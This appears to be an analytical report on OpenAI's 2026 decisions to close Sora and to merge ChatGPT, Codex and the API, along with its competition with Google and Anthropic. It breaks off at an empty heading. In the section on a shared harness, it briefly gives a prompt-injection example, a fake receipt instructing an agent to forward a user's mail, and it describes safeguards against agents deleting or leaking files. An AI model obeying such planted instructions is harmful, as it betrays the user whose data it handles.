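The technology analyst Benedict Evans doubted the policy from the start. In his newsletter of 22 March, under the heading "OpenAI re-re-refocuses", Evans (2026) argued that the browser, the video app, the device and the rest had been experiments in finding something more durable than a model that rivals could match, and that OpenAI would still not know what its advantage was after dropping them. The Instant Checkout experiment partly answers his criticism. Five months of trying it showed that few merchants or shoppers wanted it in that form, so stopping it was reasonable. But OpenAI was back in payments by November, so it evidently still believed that ChatGPT could be a place to buy things.

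## Why did OpenAI close Sora?

OpenAI said it closed Sora, its video generator, because demand for computing power was growing. The evidence mostly supports this. By early 2026 Sora was using scarce chips for a shrinking audience, and its technology differed from that of ChatGPT and Codex, so progress on video did little for OpenAI's other products. Disputes over copyright and deepfakes made Sora harder to defend, but they were probably not the deciding factor. The best-known figure for its cost, $15 million a day, is an outside estimate from late 2025 and is about fifteen times the daily loss the Wall Street Journal later reported.

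### From research preview to social app

OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that turned written descriptions into short, realistic videos, in February 2024. The preview amazed people, but OpenAI took another ten months to release an updated version, Sora Turbo. By then many competitors had video models, and the reception was mixed, according to VentureBeat.

OpenAI's researchers hoped that a model like Sora, trained on enough video, would come to understand the physical world as well as produce film clips. In its launch post for Sora 2, OpenAI called the original 2024 model "the GPT‑1 moment for video", after the company's first, primitive language model. The 2024 model picked up simple forms of object permanence as OpenAI trained it with more compute. For example, a ball that rolled behind a box would reappear on the other side.

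OpenAI released Sora 2 and an iPhone app on 30 September 2025. The model generated videos with synchronized dialogue and sound effects. The app let people put themselves into short videos and share them, and OpenAI hoped it would grow into a social network, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Invited users could make about five ten-second videos a day for free. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could make 15-second clips, and Pro subscribers could make clips of up to 25 seconds at a higher resolution, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. OpenAI opened the model to developers through the API on 6 October.

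The app started well. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026), citing the analytics firm Appfigures, reports 100,000 downloads on the first day, even though users needed an invitation. Sora topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

### The fall in use

Interest in Sora faded within about two months. New downloads fell 32 percent from November to December, when most apps do well, according to Appfigures data in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). User spending was also falling. Axios, citing TechCrunch, reports that downloads had dropped 45 percent by January, when Sora was no longer among the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the United States.

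Daily use is a better measure of whether people stayed than downloads, which count only new users. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sora peaked at about one million daily users and later fell below 500,000, according to the games site Kotaku. Even at its peak, Sora's audience was tiny compared with ChatGPT's.

It is less clear why people left Sora. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) cites industry sources who said it had been lagging behind competing video models, so some users may have moved to better tools. Others may have lost interest as the novelty wore off.

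Weak retention mattered because OpenAI had planned Sora as a social network, which depends on people coming back. A company can justify early losses on a social network only if it expects the audience to grow. Weak retention does not explain the closure by itself, though, because an app with fewer users also makes fewer videos and needs fewer chips.

### The Disney agreement

Sora's downloads were already falling when OpenAI and Disney announced a three-year agreement in December 2025. Disney would license more than 200 of its characters, including Mickey Mouse and Cinderella, for AI videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. *AI plot twist* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes OpenAI's right to use the characters as exclusive.

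Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) adds that the deal was entirely in stock warrants instead of a cash licensing fee. A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares at a set price, so Disney's compensation for the characters would apparently have depended on OpenAI's future value.

None of this took effect. The two companies had not finalized the agreement when OpenAI closed Sora, and a person familiar with the situation told Axios that no money had changed hands.

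Disney had almost no warning. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* cites a Reuters report that the Disney teams working on Sora heard about the closure shortly after a joint meeting with OpenAI. Dev.ua's *Sora cost OpenAI $1 million per day* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Disney's executives were shocked to learn of it less than an hour before the announcement. The accounts are compatible, since they may describe different people on the same day. Publicly, a Disney spokesperson said the company respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business", according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026).

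OpenAI could do without the money, since its latest funding round raised more than $120 billion. The agreement was worth more as a sign that Hollywood might accept AI video, but it was a limited sign because no other studio had signed a similar deal with OpenAI, as Oreskovic points out.

### The closure in two stages

Until the day before the announcement, OpenAI acted as if Sora would continue. On 12 March 2026 it let developers make longer, sharper videos, and on 19 March it added an editor to the app, according to TechInformed. Between those dates it retired the first version of Sora for American users and removed the images and videos they had made with it. According to a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, Sora 2 would be the only video tool from then on. On 23 March, OpenAI published a guide to using Sora safely.

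Altman told staff on 24 March that the company would shut down every product that used its video models. The Wall Street Journal broke the news, and OpenAI confirmed it in a four-sentence post on X. Cartoon Brew concludes from the guide that OpenAI decided in a hurry. But senior executives may have decided earlier without telling the people working on Sora. Simo had warned staff about "side quests" at least a week before the announcement.

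OpenAI closed the website and app on 26 April and shut down the Sora 2 models and the API on 24 September, as scheduled. *Video generation with Sora*, a developer guide that OpenAI now keeps only for reference, records the September shutdown and says there is no one-to-one replacement, so developers who still wanted video had to find another supplier.

In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI urged users to export their videos as soon as possible. The company said it might offer a final export period after the closure and would then permanently delete all data connected with their use of Sora. It set no date for the deletion, and it is unclear whether the deletion is complete. Customers could spend unused credits on Codex.

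### What Sora cost

Reports about Sora's finances repeat two very different figures, about $15 million a day (roughly $5.5 billion a year) and about $1 million a day (roughly $365 million a year).

**The $15 million figure** is an estimate, published by Forbes in late 2025, of what making users' videos might cost OpenAI. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* explains that the estimate depended on several changing quantities, including chip prices, the model's efficiency and the number of videos. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, told Forbes that one ten-second clip could cost OpenAI about $1.30.

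The estimate of $15 million a day seems too high. At $1.30 a clip, that would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day. Sora had about one million daily users at its peak, so they would have had to make an average of 11 or 12 clips each per day. That is more than twice the free allowance of about five, and many people on a video app only watch. The estimate could still be right for the first weeks if OpenAI allowed more free videos then, or if subscribers made many long ones.

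Bill Peebles, who led Sora, gave the estimate some support when he wrote on 30 October 2025 that the economics were "currently completely unsustainable". This confirms that OpenAI was losing money on each user, but not how much.

In its account of the closure, the Wall Street Journal wrote that "Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day," attributing this to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The source may have seen internal numbers, which would make the figure better evidence than an outside calculation, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

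The Journal's figure is a loss (costs minus income), while Forbes estimated costs alone. Headlines that said Sora "cost" or "burned" $1 million a day did not make this distinction. But Sora's income was too small to explain the gap between the two figures. Noqta, a minor outlet that gives no source for the number, puts Sora's revenue at about $500,000 a month, or less than $17,000 a day. Even fifty times that amount would be less than $1 million a day. Most of the gap must come from Forbes's assumptions, the fall in use, or cheaper ways of running the model.

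Any loss figure for Sora also depends on how much ChatGPT subscription revenue OpenAI attributes to it. Most of Sora's revenue came from subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, and a Plus subscriber might use Sora once and ChatGPT every day.

The lower figure fits what we know about Sora's use in 2026. At $1.30 a clip, $1 million a day buys about 770,000 clips, or between one and two for each of just under 500,000 users. This is only a rough check, because the price per clip is an estimate from months earlier.

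The day after the announcement, Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) still presented the older Forbes estimate as what OpenAI was spending at the time, although Sora had lost half its audience since its peak.

Whether cost explains the closure depends on which figure is right. OpenAI was bringing in about $65 million a day in March 2026. A cost of $15 million a day would have taken nearly a quarter of that, enough to make almost any company stop. The $1 million daily loss given by the Journal's source would have been about 1.5 percent of revenue, and Disney's planned investment would have covered it for nearly three years, almost the full term of the agreement. If that figure is right, OpenAI could afford to keep Sora running.

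OpenAI was short of chips across the company, and they were harder to replace than money. A chip generating a Sora video could not run Codex at the same time. Sora's share of resources had surprised some OpenAI employees, who saw little demand for it, according to PetaPixel's account of the Journal's report. Training added to the cost, and OpenAI also cancelled its training runs for new video models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. It is unclear whether the $1 million figure includes any of that work.

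### Two branches of the tech tree

Brockman gave a technical reason for choosing Sora when OpenAI had to cut something. He told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the Sora models "are a different branch of the tech tree than the core reasoning GPT series". In strategy games, a tech tree is a chart in which each invention unlocks the next, and a player who spends resources on one branch has less left for the others.

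The branches differ in how the models work. A GPT model generates tokens one at a time, predicting each from those before it. Sora used diffusion, in which a model starts with random noise, like television static, and removes a little at each step until a picture or video appears. A company that develops both has to maintain two lines of research and two sets of large training runs.

Progress on the GPT branch also benefits more products. A single training run that makes a GPT model better at following long instructions can benefit ChatGPT, Codex and every developer who uses the API. A better diffusion model for video would have improved Sora and little else that OpenAI sold. Brockman called the results of the two branches "two different artifacts" and said it was very hard to sustain both with limited compute.

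Brockman also used this to explain why ChatGPT still makes images. Many image generators use diffusion, but he said that OpenAI's is "actually based on the GPT architecture". It is trained on different data, but the core technology is the same. He said the same of speech, which OpenAI could add by slightly adjusting the one model. By his account, OpenAI kept image generation and dropped video because of how each was built.

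Brockman's argument about architecture is coherent, but it does not rule out popularity as a reason for the decision. In the same answer, he said that image generation had been "very, very popular within ChatGPT". Sora was losing users. OpenAI would probably have kept image generation and dropped Sora even if both had run on the same kind of model.

The architecture doesn't explain the timing either, because Sora was already on a separate branch when OpenAI launched the app in September 2025 and made the agreement with Disney in December. By March 2026, OpenAI had less compute to spare for such a project. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company's top two applications were now a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that OpenAI did not have enough compute even for those. He was defending a decision the company had already made, but his account matches the Journal's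 report that OpenAI moved chips to coding, business software and agents under pressure from Anthropic.

When Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, he answered "absolutely, yes" and said that companies in the field have to make bets. Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, by contrast, carried on with video, as The Information noted in October.

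### Copyright and deepfakes

Sora caused problems from the start. Users copied characters from *Dragon Ball Z* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and made videos of Altman grilling Pikachu, according to Kotaku. Others made convincing fakes of public figures. TechCrunch called Sora "the creepiest app on your phone", according to Noqta. OpenAI had anticipated some of these problems. The *Sora 2 System Card*, a safety document published with the model, acknowledged that the model's new abilities required considering new risks.

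These disputes could have contributed to the closure. They exposed OpenAI to legal claims from the characters' owners and tied its name to what critics call "slop", low-quality videos made in bulk to catch attention. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, people inside OpenAI were increasingly worried that such videos would damage the brand. Oreskovic also speculates that OpenAI may have found the legal and reputational risks too much trouble.

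OpenAI's actions do not suggest that these worries were decisive. The Disney agreement showed one way to turn a copyright dispute into a license. In its guide of 23 March, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards and stricter protections for videos of children and teenagers, which would have been pointless if it had already judged the app too dangerous to run. After announcing the closure, it kept the app open for another month and the API for another six. A company that mainly feared lawsuits would have had reason to close both sooner, although OpenAI also owed its paying developers some notice.

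Sam Gregory, the executive director of Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI and deepfakes, reached a similar conclusion. He told Field he was not sorry to lose a tool for making slop, but he was angry that companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not because of real harm.

His larger criticism was that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone". He argued that in six months OpenAI had made it normal for people to be unsure whether what they see online is real, from comedy clips to "conflict footage from Iran". Field likewise wrote that Sora left a legacy of eroded trust.

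Gregory is right that the closure has limited reach. OpenAI can delete the videos on its own servers, but not the copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere, and other companies still offer similar tools. Those tools also make it hard to tell how much of the damage Sora caused. Neither Gregory nor Field measures how far trust has fallen, and people had reasons to doubt online video before September 2025. Sora's particular contribution was probably to make realistic fakes easy and entertaining for many people at once.

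### Robotics, and a possible return

OpenAI closed the product but kept the research. Its spokesperson said the Sora team would continue to work on "world simulation research to advance robotics", meaning models that predict how objects move and respond. For example, a robot about to push a cup across a table needs to predict whether the cup will slide or tip over. A model that can produce a believable video of that push has learned something about how the cup will move, and a robot could in principle use the model to test an action before trying it.

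This was close to Sora's original purpose. OpenAI had described Sora as a step toward simulating the physical world before building a social app on it. The long-term goal is now "automating the physical economy", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown*. Brockman expects robotics to be transformative but told Kantrowitz that it was "still a little bit in the research phase".

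Keeping the research weakens the tech tree argument a little, because OpenAI is still paying for both branches. But a research team does not have to make videos on demand for half a million people a day, and it can wait for chips when customers need them. The team continued without Peebles, who left in April.

Peebles returned to video with the start-up that has been negotiating to take over Sora. In September, before news of those talks, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that the company would train its own models. Taking over Sora could spare the start-up much of the cost of training a model from scratch, and 智东西 reports that a deal would give the founders enough access to customize Sora heavily. Through its shares in the start-up, OpenAI could profit from video again without running a video product. Neither side has published the terms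 that would determine whether OpenAI would still have to supply the chips.

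## Why merge ChatGPT, Codex and the API?

Brockman and Sottiaux argued that ChatGPT and Codex had become two versions of the same system, and that OpenAI should build it only once. Brockman added that the company lacked the compute for everything it wanted to do. Their engineering argument is good and explains most of the plan. The compute shortage explains why OpenAI cut projects, but the company could have dealt with it without putting the remaining products under one manager.

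### How the products came to overlap

Codex had been growing beyond programming for about six months. In OpenAI's *Codex is for Everyone* (2026), an event recording posted the day before the reorganization, Sottiaux said that software engineers spend perhaps 20 to 30 percent of their time writing code and the rest on bug reports, priorities and discussions. Codex wrote better code when it could also read a team's documents, so his team kept connecting it to more sources. By May, he said, most tasks people gave Codex were not coding tasks. He gave no breakdown, and many of these may still have been programmers' work, such as investigating a bug report.

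ChatGPT was moving toward the same point from the other direction. It used to remember nothing between conversations, which Brockman compared to talking to a stranger when he spoke to Kantrowitz in the spring. Then OpenAI added memory and let users connect their email and calendar. An assistant that can read a user's calendar is close to being able to change it, but it still needs tools and permission to use them.

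Both products therefore needed a capable model, a harness, a memory of the user, connections to other software and rules about what the agent may do without asking. Brockman said OpenAI had built several slightly different versions of the harness and was reducing them to one. He cared much more about this shared technology than about the super app, which he called the tip of an iceberg.

The duplication had also become more expensive. In a joint podcast with Altman, summarized in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*, Brockman said that OpenAI used to put very thin layers of software on top of its models, but that the layer was now "very fat". Building two thick layers that do nearly the same job is harder to justify than building two thin ones.

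The basic idea predates Brockman's memo. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, based on an earlier interview with Codex's developers, describes a plan for one general assistant, ChatGPT, with special interfaces for groups such as programmers.

### An expense report, done twice

Suppose a saleswoman has to file an expense report for a trip to Chicago. With separate products, she might start in ChatGPT, which can read her email and calendar. It finds the hotel bill and works out which dinner was with a client. The other receipts are in a folder on her laptop, so she turns to Codex, which can open the folder and fill in her company's spreadsheet. But Codex has no record of her conversation with ChatGPT, so she has to paste in the list of dinners and explain the trip again. If a taxi receipt is missing, she has to connect her email a second time before Codex can look for it.

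OpenAI duplicates more work than she does. Two teams each maintain a loop that calls the model, a connection to her email, a store of past conversations and a way to ask her before sending anything. If her email provider changes how other software logs in, both teams have to update their code. OpenAI would also have to defend both harnesses against prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a fake receipt that tells the agent to forward her mail. A fix for one harness might not work in the other.

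With a shared harness, she only has to ask once. Chen (2026) explains in *Unlocking the Codex harness* how Codex organizes such a job. The conversation is a "thread", and each request starts a "turn" made up of "items", such as a message, a command or a request for approval. For the expense report, the harness would open a thread, load the saleswoman's login and settings, check her calendar, read the receipts and fill in the spreadsheet, reporting each step to the app as an item. Before submitting the form, it would send her a request for approval and pause until she allowed or refused it.

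In this arrangement, the app only displays the items and passes on her answers. The same harness could serve a phone app that shows her a short summary and a button, and a programmer's editor that shows every command. This is what Brockman meant when he said OpenAI could point the shared layer at particular uses "in a very thin way". He thought some fields, such as finance or law, might get a small plug-in or a screen of their own, but that most would not need one.

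OpenAI had already made this change within Codex. Codex began in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. When OpenAI built a version for the code editor VS Code, Chen writes, its engineers wanted to reuse the same agent loop, so they created a protocol, now called the App Server, that lets an app control the harness. The Codex desktop app and outside editors such as JetBrains and Xcode later used it too. The terminal version still connected directly to the harness, which had made early work fast but left that version as a special case. In February 2026, OpenAI planned to move it to the App Server as well.

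That is good evidence that one harness can serve several apps for programmers, but weaker evidence that it can serve ChatGPT, which has a much larger and more varied audience.

The API belongs with ChatGPT and Codex because Codex is built on it. In their June 2026 talk *The Golden Age of AI Engineering*, Embiricos and Huet (2026) presented OpenAI's technology as a stack of six layers. The table lists the layers from the bottom up and uses the expense report to show what each one does.

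| Layer | Job | In the expense report |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Interpret the material and produce the next step | Recognize a taxi receipt and its total |
| Responses API | Carries prompts to the models and returns their output | Sends the receipt and brings back the total |
| Codex harness | Runs the loop, the tools and the permissions | Opens the folder and edits the spreadsheet |
| App Server | Connects the harness to an app | Reports each step and passes on the approval |
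| App | Shows the work to the user | Displays the finished form |
| Plugins | Add connections and abilities | Reach the email account and the calendar |

Codex and outside developers who pay for the API use the same lower layers of this stack, so both benefit if OpenAI makes the Responses API better at long tasks. Separate organizations could coordinate such work, but each would have its own deadlines and priorities.

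The harness also affects how the models are trained. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness", so they learn to use its tools and recover from its errors. A model trained with one set of tools may do worse with another. With two harnesses, OpenAI would have to train for both or accept that new models would work less well in one product. This is probably the best argument for a single organization, because the people who train the model and the people who write the harness have to work closely together. However, OpenAI has not published how many engineers or how much time it expected to save, so nobody outside the company can say how large the benefit was.

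### The compute ranking

Brockman cited a shortage of compute in defending the end of Sora. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's top priorities were a personal assistant that knows its user's goals and an AI that can "go and solve hard problems for you", and that the company could not fully supply even those two. He also expected decisions about compute to become more painful as the models improved, because people would have more reasons to use them.

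A shortage of this kind forces a company to choose which products get compute. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute, and the assistant could use 70, the problem solver 60 and a video app 20, it would have to turn down requests for 50 units. It could close the video app and give the other two products 50 each, but it could do that with two separate product teams, each with a fixed budget. Merging the teams would not add any compute.

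The Next Web quoted Brockman on the compute shortage and then wrote, without explaining the connection, that a company short of resources "cannot maintain separate product teams". *OpenAI's Unified Agentic Platform* (Vaughan, 2026) attributes much the same reasoning to Brockman himself. Brockman's claims in the interview with Kantrowitz were narrower. He said that limited compute made it hard to develop two different kinds of model, giving Sora as the example, and that OpenAI was replacing several harnesses with one. ChatGPT and Codex already used the same family of models, so having two teams mainly took up engineers' time. It used extra compute only where the teams trained or tested separate versions.

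A single manager can still make rationing chips easier. When two products have separate heads, each will argue for more chips, and someone above them has to decide. A person responsible for both can move capacity to wherever it does the most good. This is only a modest reason to merge the teams, because Altman already had authority over both compute and products. OpenAI also gave its main products separate managers in January 2026, even though Brockman had spent all of 2025 trying to secure more chips.

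The merger could even make the shortage worse. Brockman wanted to bring agents, which use more compute, to ChatGPT's audience. If 1 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users took up agents, that would be nine million people, three times as many as used Codex in early April. Altman answered, in the podcast summarized by The AI Corner, that OpenAI rents or buys compute and resells it "at a margin", so more demand is good for business. That works for customers who pay, but most of ChatGPT's users did not.

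### The super app as OpenAI planned it

OpenAI confirmed on 19 March 2026 that it would combine ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser into one desktop application. In a note to employees that day, Simo wrote that the company had spread its efforts "across too many apps and stacks", which slowed it down and made it harder to reach the quality it wanted. A stack is the set of software layers under a product, so she was objecting to duplicated software as well as the number of apps.

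According to Reuters' *OpenAI to Combine ChatGPT, Codex and Browser into One Superapp* (2026), Brockman would temporarily oversee the product overhaul and related organizational changes, while Simo would lead the sales team as it prepared to market the new app. Brockman was therefore in charge of combining the products two weeks before Simo went on leave and he took over the rest of her product work, so the merger is less likely to have been an idea he introduced in her absence.

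Brockman described the app to Kantrowitz as a single place to ask for anything a computer can do. The agent would be able to use a web browser while the user watched. Conversations about code, work and private life would share one memory. Asked whether the app was for business or personal use, he compared it to a laptop, which is for both.

The gradual release, with an extended Codex first and ChatGPT and Atlas later, applied only to computers. Vaughan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Superapp Pivot* that ChatGPT would stay a separate app on phones. So even the full plan would have left people with one OpenAI app on their computer and another on their phone.

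OpenAI started with Codex because, according to Brockman, the Codex app was already both a general agent harness and an agent that could write software. The harness could also work with spreadsheets and text documents, and OpenAI's staff had begun using it that way. One member of the communications team had connected it to Slack and email to sort through feedback.

But Brockman admitted that the app was hard for non-programmers to use. They ran into setup errors that a developer would know how to fix. He called removing these barriers "the much easier part, in some sense", now that the AI was capable. Sottiaux had been less confident a few months earlier, when he said his team had not yet solved the interface problem.

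In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, Dresser (2026) presented the app to business customers on 8 April as the main place where employees would work with agents. She described it alongside Frontier, a separate OpenAI system that companies use to build and manage all their agents. She said customers were tired of AI tools that don't work together. OpenAI nonetheless offered large companies two products, one for employees and one for the people who supervise the agents.

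Brockman told Kantrowitz that the complete vision should be out in pieces "over the next couple of months". By the May reorganization there was still no launch date, and the plan had begun to change. In March, the plan was to move ChatGPT into the Codex app. In June, Nolan described turning ChatGPT into the super app, with Codex as the engine inside it. The engineering could be much the same either way, but the later plan was easier for users to accept because hundreds of millions of them could keep an app they knew instead of moving to Codex.

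### Do consumers and programmers want the same product?

Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg doesn't need threads, folders and approval requests. Sottiaux made a similar point at the OpenAI event, no more than two days before he took over ChatGPT. Asked what would make people who don't code leave ChatGPT, he said he did not expect everyone to move to Codex. He recommended Codex for work on files and for jobs that run in the background, but still used ChatGPT for quick answers.

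The objection also has a cultural version. Super apps such as WeChat and Alipay are part of daily life in China, but Western companies have mostly failed to copy them, partly because people in the United States and Europe are used to switching between specialized apps, as Nolan points out.

Sottiaux told Nolan that OpenAI wanted one simple interface to a personal agent that learns about its user, and was not trying to reproduce WeChat. He said that "fundamentally the technology doesn't look that different" between home and work, because in both cases the agent needs the right information and tools and has to act without taking undue risks.

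Sottiaux's argument supports the shared platform in Brockman's memo much better than it supports the single experience. Booking a family holiday and booking a business trip involve nearly the same steps, so the same harness can handle both. But a programmer may want the screen to show every command, while a parent may want to see only the price.

When OpenAI launched its Astra model later in the year, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery asked Brockman whether building a new ChatGPT on Codex amounted to "shipping the internal org chart", meaning that the product suited the company's structure and left customers to adapt. Brockman replied that OpenAI did have to help a billion users get used to a new kind of product. He thought the AI could do some of the teaching, for example by telling a user that it could help more if she connected her calendar.

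He also gave a reason for pushing people beyond chat. Someone who uses ChatGPT in place of a search engine may not notice when the model becomes more intelligent. If so, OpenAI could spend heavily on better models and most of its audience would see little difference. An agent that books a haircut or buys tickets gives them a way to benefit from those improvements. This explains why OpenAI wanted its users to want an agent, but Operator's failure was a reason to doubt that they did.

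Sottiaux said at the May event that the main obstacle to selling agents to companies was trust, not the models' ability, since an agent could delete sensitive files or email them to the wrong person. His team's response included limits on folder and network access, and a feature called auto-review, in which a second agent checks the first one's actions and stops any that are too risky. A shared harness lets OpenAI build such protections once for everyone, but a flaw in them can affect every product.

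### What developers need from the API

Businesses that build on OpenAI's API need it to keep working the same way. If OpenAI changes the format for requests to suit ChatGPT, a law firm's search tool that depends on the old format breaks. Putting the API under the head of a consumer product could make such changes more likely.

OpenAI's engineers had dealt with a version of this problem in the App Server. They first wrote it for their own use and did not design it to be stable. When outside companies wanted to build on it, according to Chen, OpenAI redesigned it to be backward compatible, so an older app can work with a newer server. Xcode, for instance, can get bug fixes by switching to a newer version of the harness without changing its own code.

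Embiricos and Huet added that OpenAI uses the App Server for its own products, so outside developers get the same interface OpenAI relies on. One independent developer used it to build a desktop app for Codex before OpenAI released its own, and OpenAI later hired him. Vaughan, who writes for developers using Codex in the terminal, likewise read the May announcement as a plan to combine the products rather than a warning that OpenAI would withdraw the older tools.

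These protections are real, but they cover only the format of the messages, so OpenAI can still change how a model behaves or drop a service. Developers who had built on Sora's API, for example, learned in March that it would close in six months. Shared machinery gives OpenAI a reason to maintain the parts of the API that ChatGPT and Codex use, but developers who depend on other parts have less protection.

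### The bet on one line of models

Brockman admitted to Kantrowitz that OpenAI might also miss an important advance by concentrating on its GPT models. He defended the choice by saying that "the sum of random vectors is zero," meaning that efforts cancel out unless they share a direction. He also said that text models would lead to AGI, and he considered the old debate about their limits settled.

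The comparison shows the advantage of focus but not which direction to choose, and a company whose efforts all point the wrong way gets further from its goal. Brockman's case therefore depends on his forecast for the GPT models. OpenAI hedged slightly by continuing its work on video models for robotics. This objection applies mostly to the company's research plan, since OpenAI could have merged its products and still funded several kinds of model, or kept the products apart and funded only one.

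The shared harness is also a risk, because software that helps today's models may hinder later ones. Brockman told Thompson that OpenAI's staff had spent much of 2026 painstakingly writing "skills", instructions that show a model the right way to do a task at the company. With Astra, a number of them made the results worse because the model could find better methods. He compared them to training wheels. A single harness makes it easier to remove such aids from every product at once, but the products may not all be ready at the same time.

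## How much did Google, Anthropic and the planned stock listing matter?

Competition mattered a lot, and Anthropic probably mattered more than Google. Anthropic was winning programmers and business customers in the spring of 2026, and two OpenAI executives acknowledged that it had got ahead in coding. Google was gaining on ChatGPT among consumers, which explains Altman's "code red" in December better than a merger with Codex in May. The planned stock listing may have added pressure to look focused, but only reporters connected it to the reorganization, and OpenAI has since postponed the listing to 2027.

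### Google and the consumer market

In its report on the reorganization, The Next Web cited figures from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. ChatGPT's share of AI web traffic had fallen from 86.7 percent to 64.5 percent in a year, while the share held by Google's chatbot, Gemini, had risen from 5.7 percent to 21.5 percent.

The Next Web's numbers were already four months old. Verma (2026), in *SimilarWeb Report Shows ChatGPT’s Share Falling While Gemini Grows Fast*, dates ChatGPT's 64.5 percent share to 2 January. By spring ChatGPT had fallen to 53.7 percent, with Gemini at 26.7 percent, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*. PPC Land puts ChatGPT's share on 26 May more than 12 points below its January level. The Next Web therefore understated how much share ChatGPT had lost by the time of the reorganization.

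A chatbot's use can grow even as its share falls. Suppose people make 1,000 visits a month to all AI chatbots, 867 of them to ChatGPT and 57 to Gemini. A year later the total has doubled to 2,000, and the shares match those of January 2026, so ChatGPT gets 1,290 visits and Gemini 430. ChatGPT's share has fallen by 22 percentage points, but its visits have grown by almost half, and it has added more visits than Gemini. If the total had grown by only about a third, ChatGPT's visits would not have changed.

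Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits falling from about 76 percent in June 2025 to 53 percent in May 2026, while its number of visits stayed roughly flat. Total visits to all chatbots must therefore have grown by more than 40 percent, with nearly all of the growth going to ChatGPT's rivals.

Visits to OpenAI fell 22 percent and visits to Gemini rose 49 percent over twelve weeks ending around the new year, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*. The winter holidays reduced traffic to all the chatbots, but they cannot explain why Gemini grew. Altman declared his "code red" in the middle of those twelve weeks.

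These figures count website visits and leave out phone apps and the API. In the United States, ChatGPT's app was still growing solidly, while Gemini's app grew more slowly than the other challengers' apps. Similarweb attributes Gemini's gains on the web to products Google already owns, such as its search engine, Android and office software.

This makes Google a weak explanation for the merger. Combining ChatGPT with Codex might give people a better reason to open ChatGPT, but it doesn't affect Google's ability to put Gemini in front of billions of people while they use other products. In March, Simo had told staff to concentrate on productivity and business customers, whereas a company worried mainly about Gemini would more likely have kept the priorities Altman set in December.

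### Anthropic and the business market

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. In the week of the reorganization, the expense management company Ramp published figures showing Anthropic ahead of OpenAI among American businesses for the first time. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that 34.4 percent of the businesses in its index paid for Anthropic's products in April and 32.3 percent paid for OpenAI's. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had barely changed.

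The index draws on card and invoice payments by more than 50,000 businesses, according to VentureBeat (2026). The sample is large, but it consists of Ramp's customers, who may not be typical. The index also counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm with thousands.

Of the businesses that used OpenAI or Anthropic, 52 percent used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). If that figure applies to the same businesses in the same month, about 23 percent of all firms in the index paid both companies, 12 percent paid only Anthropic and between 9 and 10 percent paid only OpenAI. Much of Anthropic's growth therefore came without taking customers from OpenAI, although businesses that paid both may have spent less on OpenAI as a result.

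Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, warned against treating Anthropic as the settled leader. Claude had suffered frequent outages and usage limits in the preceding weeks. Kharazian called Codex "pretty good" and said it did the same tasks more cheaply and that a business could switch at almost no cost.

Revenue is harder to compare. OpenAI's $2 billion a month in March comes to $24 billion a year. Anthropic reported an annualized $30 billion that spring, but Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in an April memo that this was about $8 billion too high. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products* summarizes her argument about sales through partners. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic can record either $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, or $80 of revenue. The profit is the same, but the first method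 makes the company look bigger. Dresser wrote that Anthropic used the first method for Amazon and Google, and that OpenAI used the second for Microsoft.

Her correction lowers Anthropic's revenue from well above OpenAI's to $22 billion, slightly below it. The Decoder points out that nobody outside the companies could check either version at the time. Annualized revenue is also an informal measure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that a company may calculate it by extending the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a single day to a full year.

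The accounting dispute matters less when looking only at business customers. They provided a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue, or roughly $10 billion a year. Even Dresser's lower figure for Anthropic is more than twice that, although it includes some consumer revenue. Smaller companies were also doing well in coding. The Next Web reported that Cursor, an AI code editor, had reached $2 billion in annualized revenue.

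### Brockman's admission

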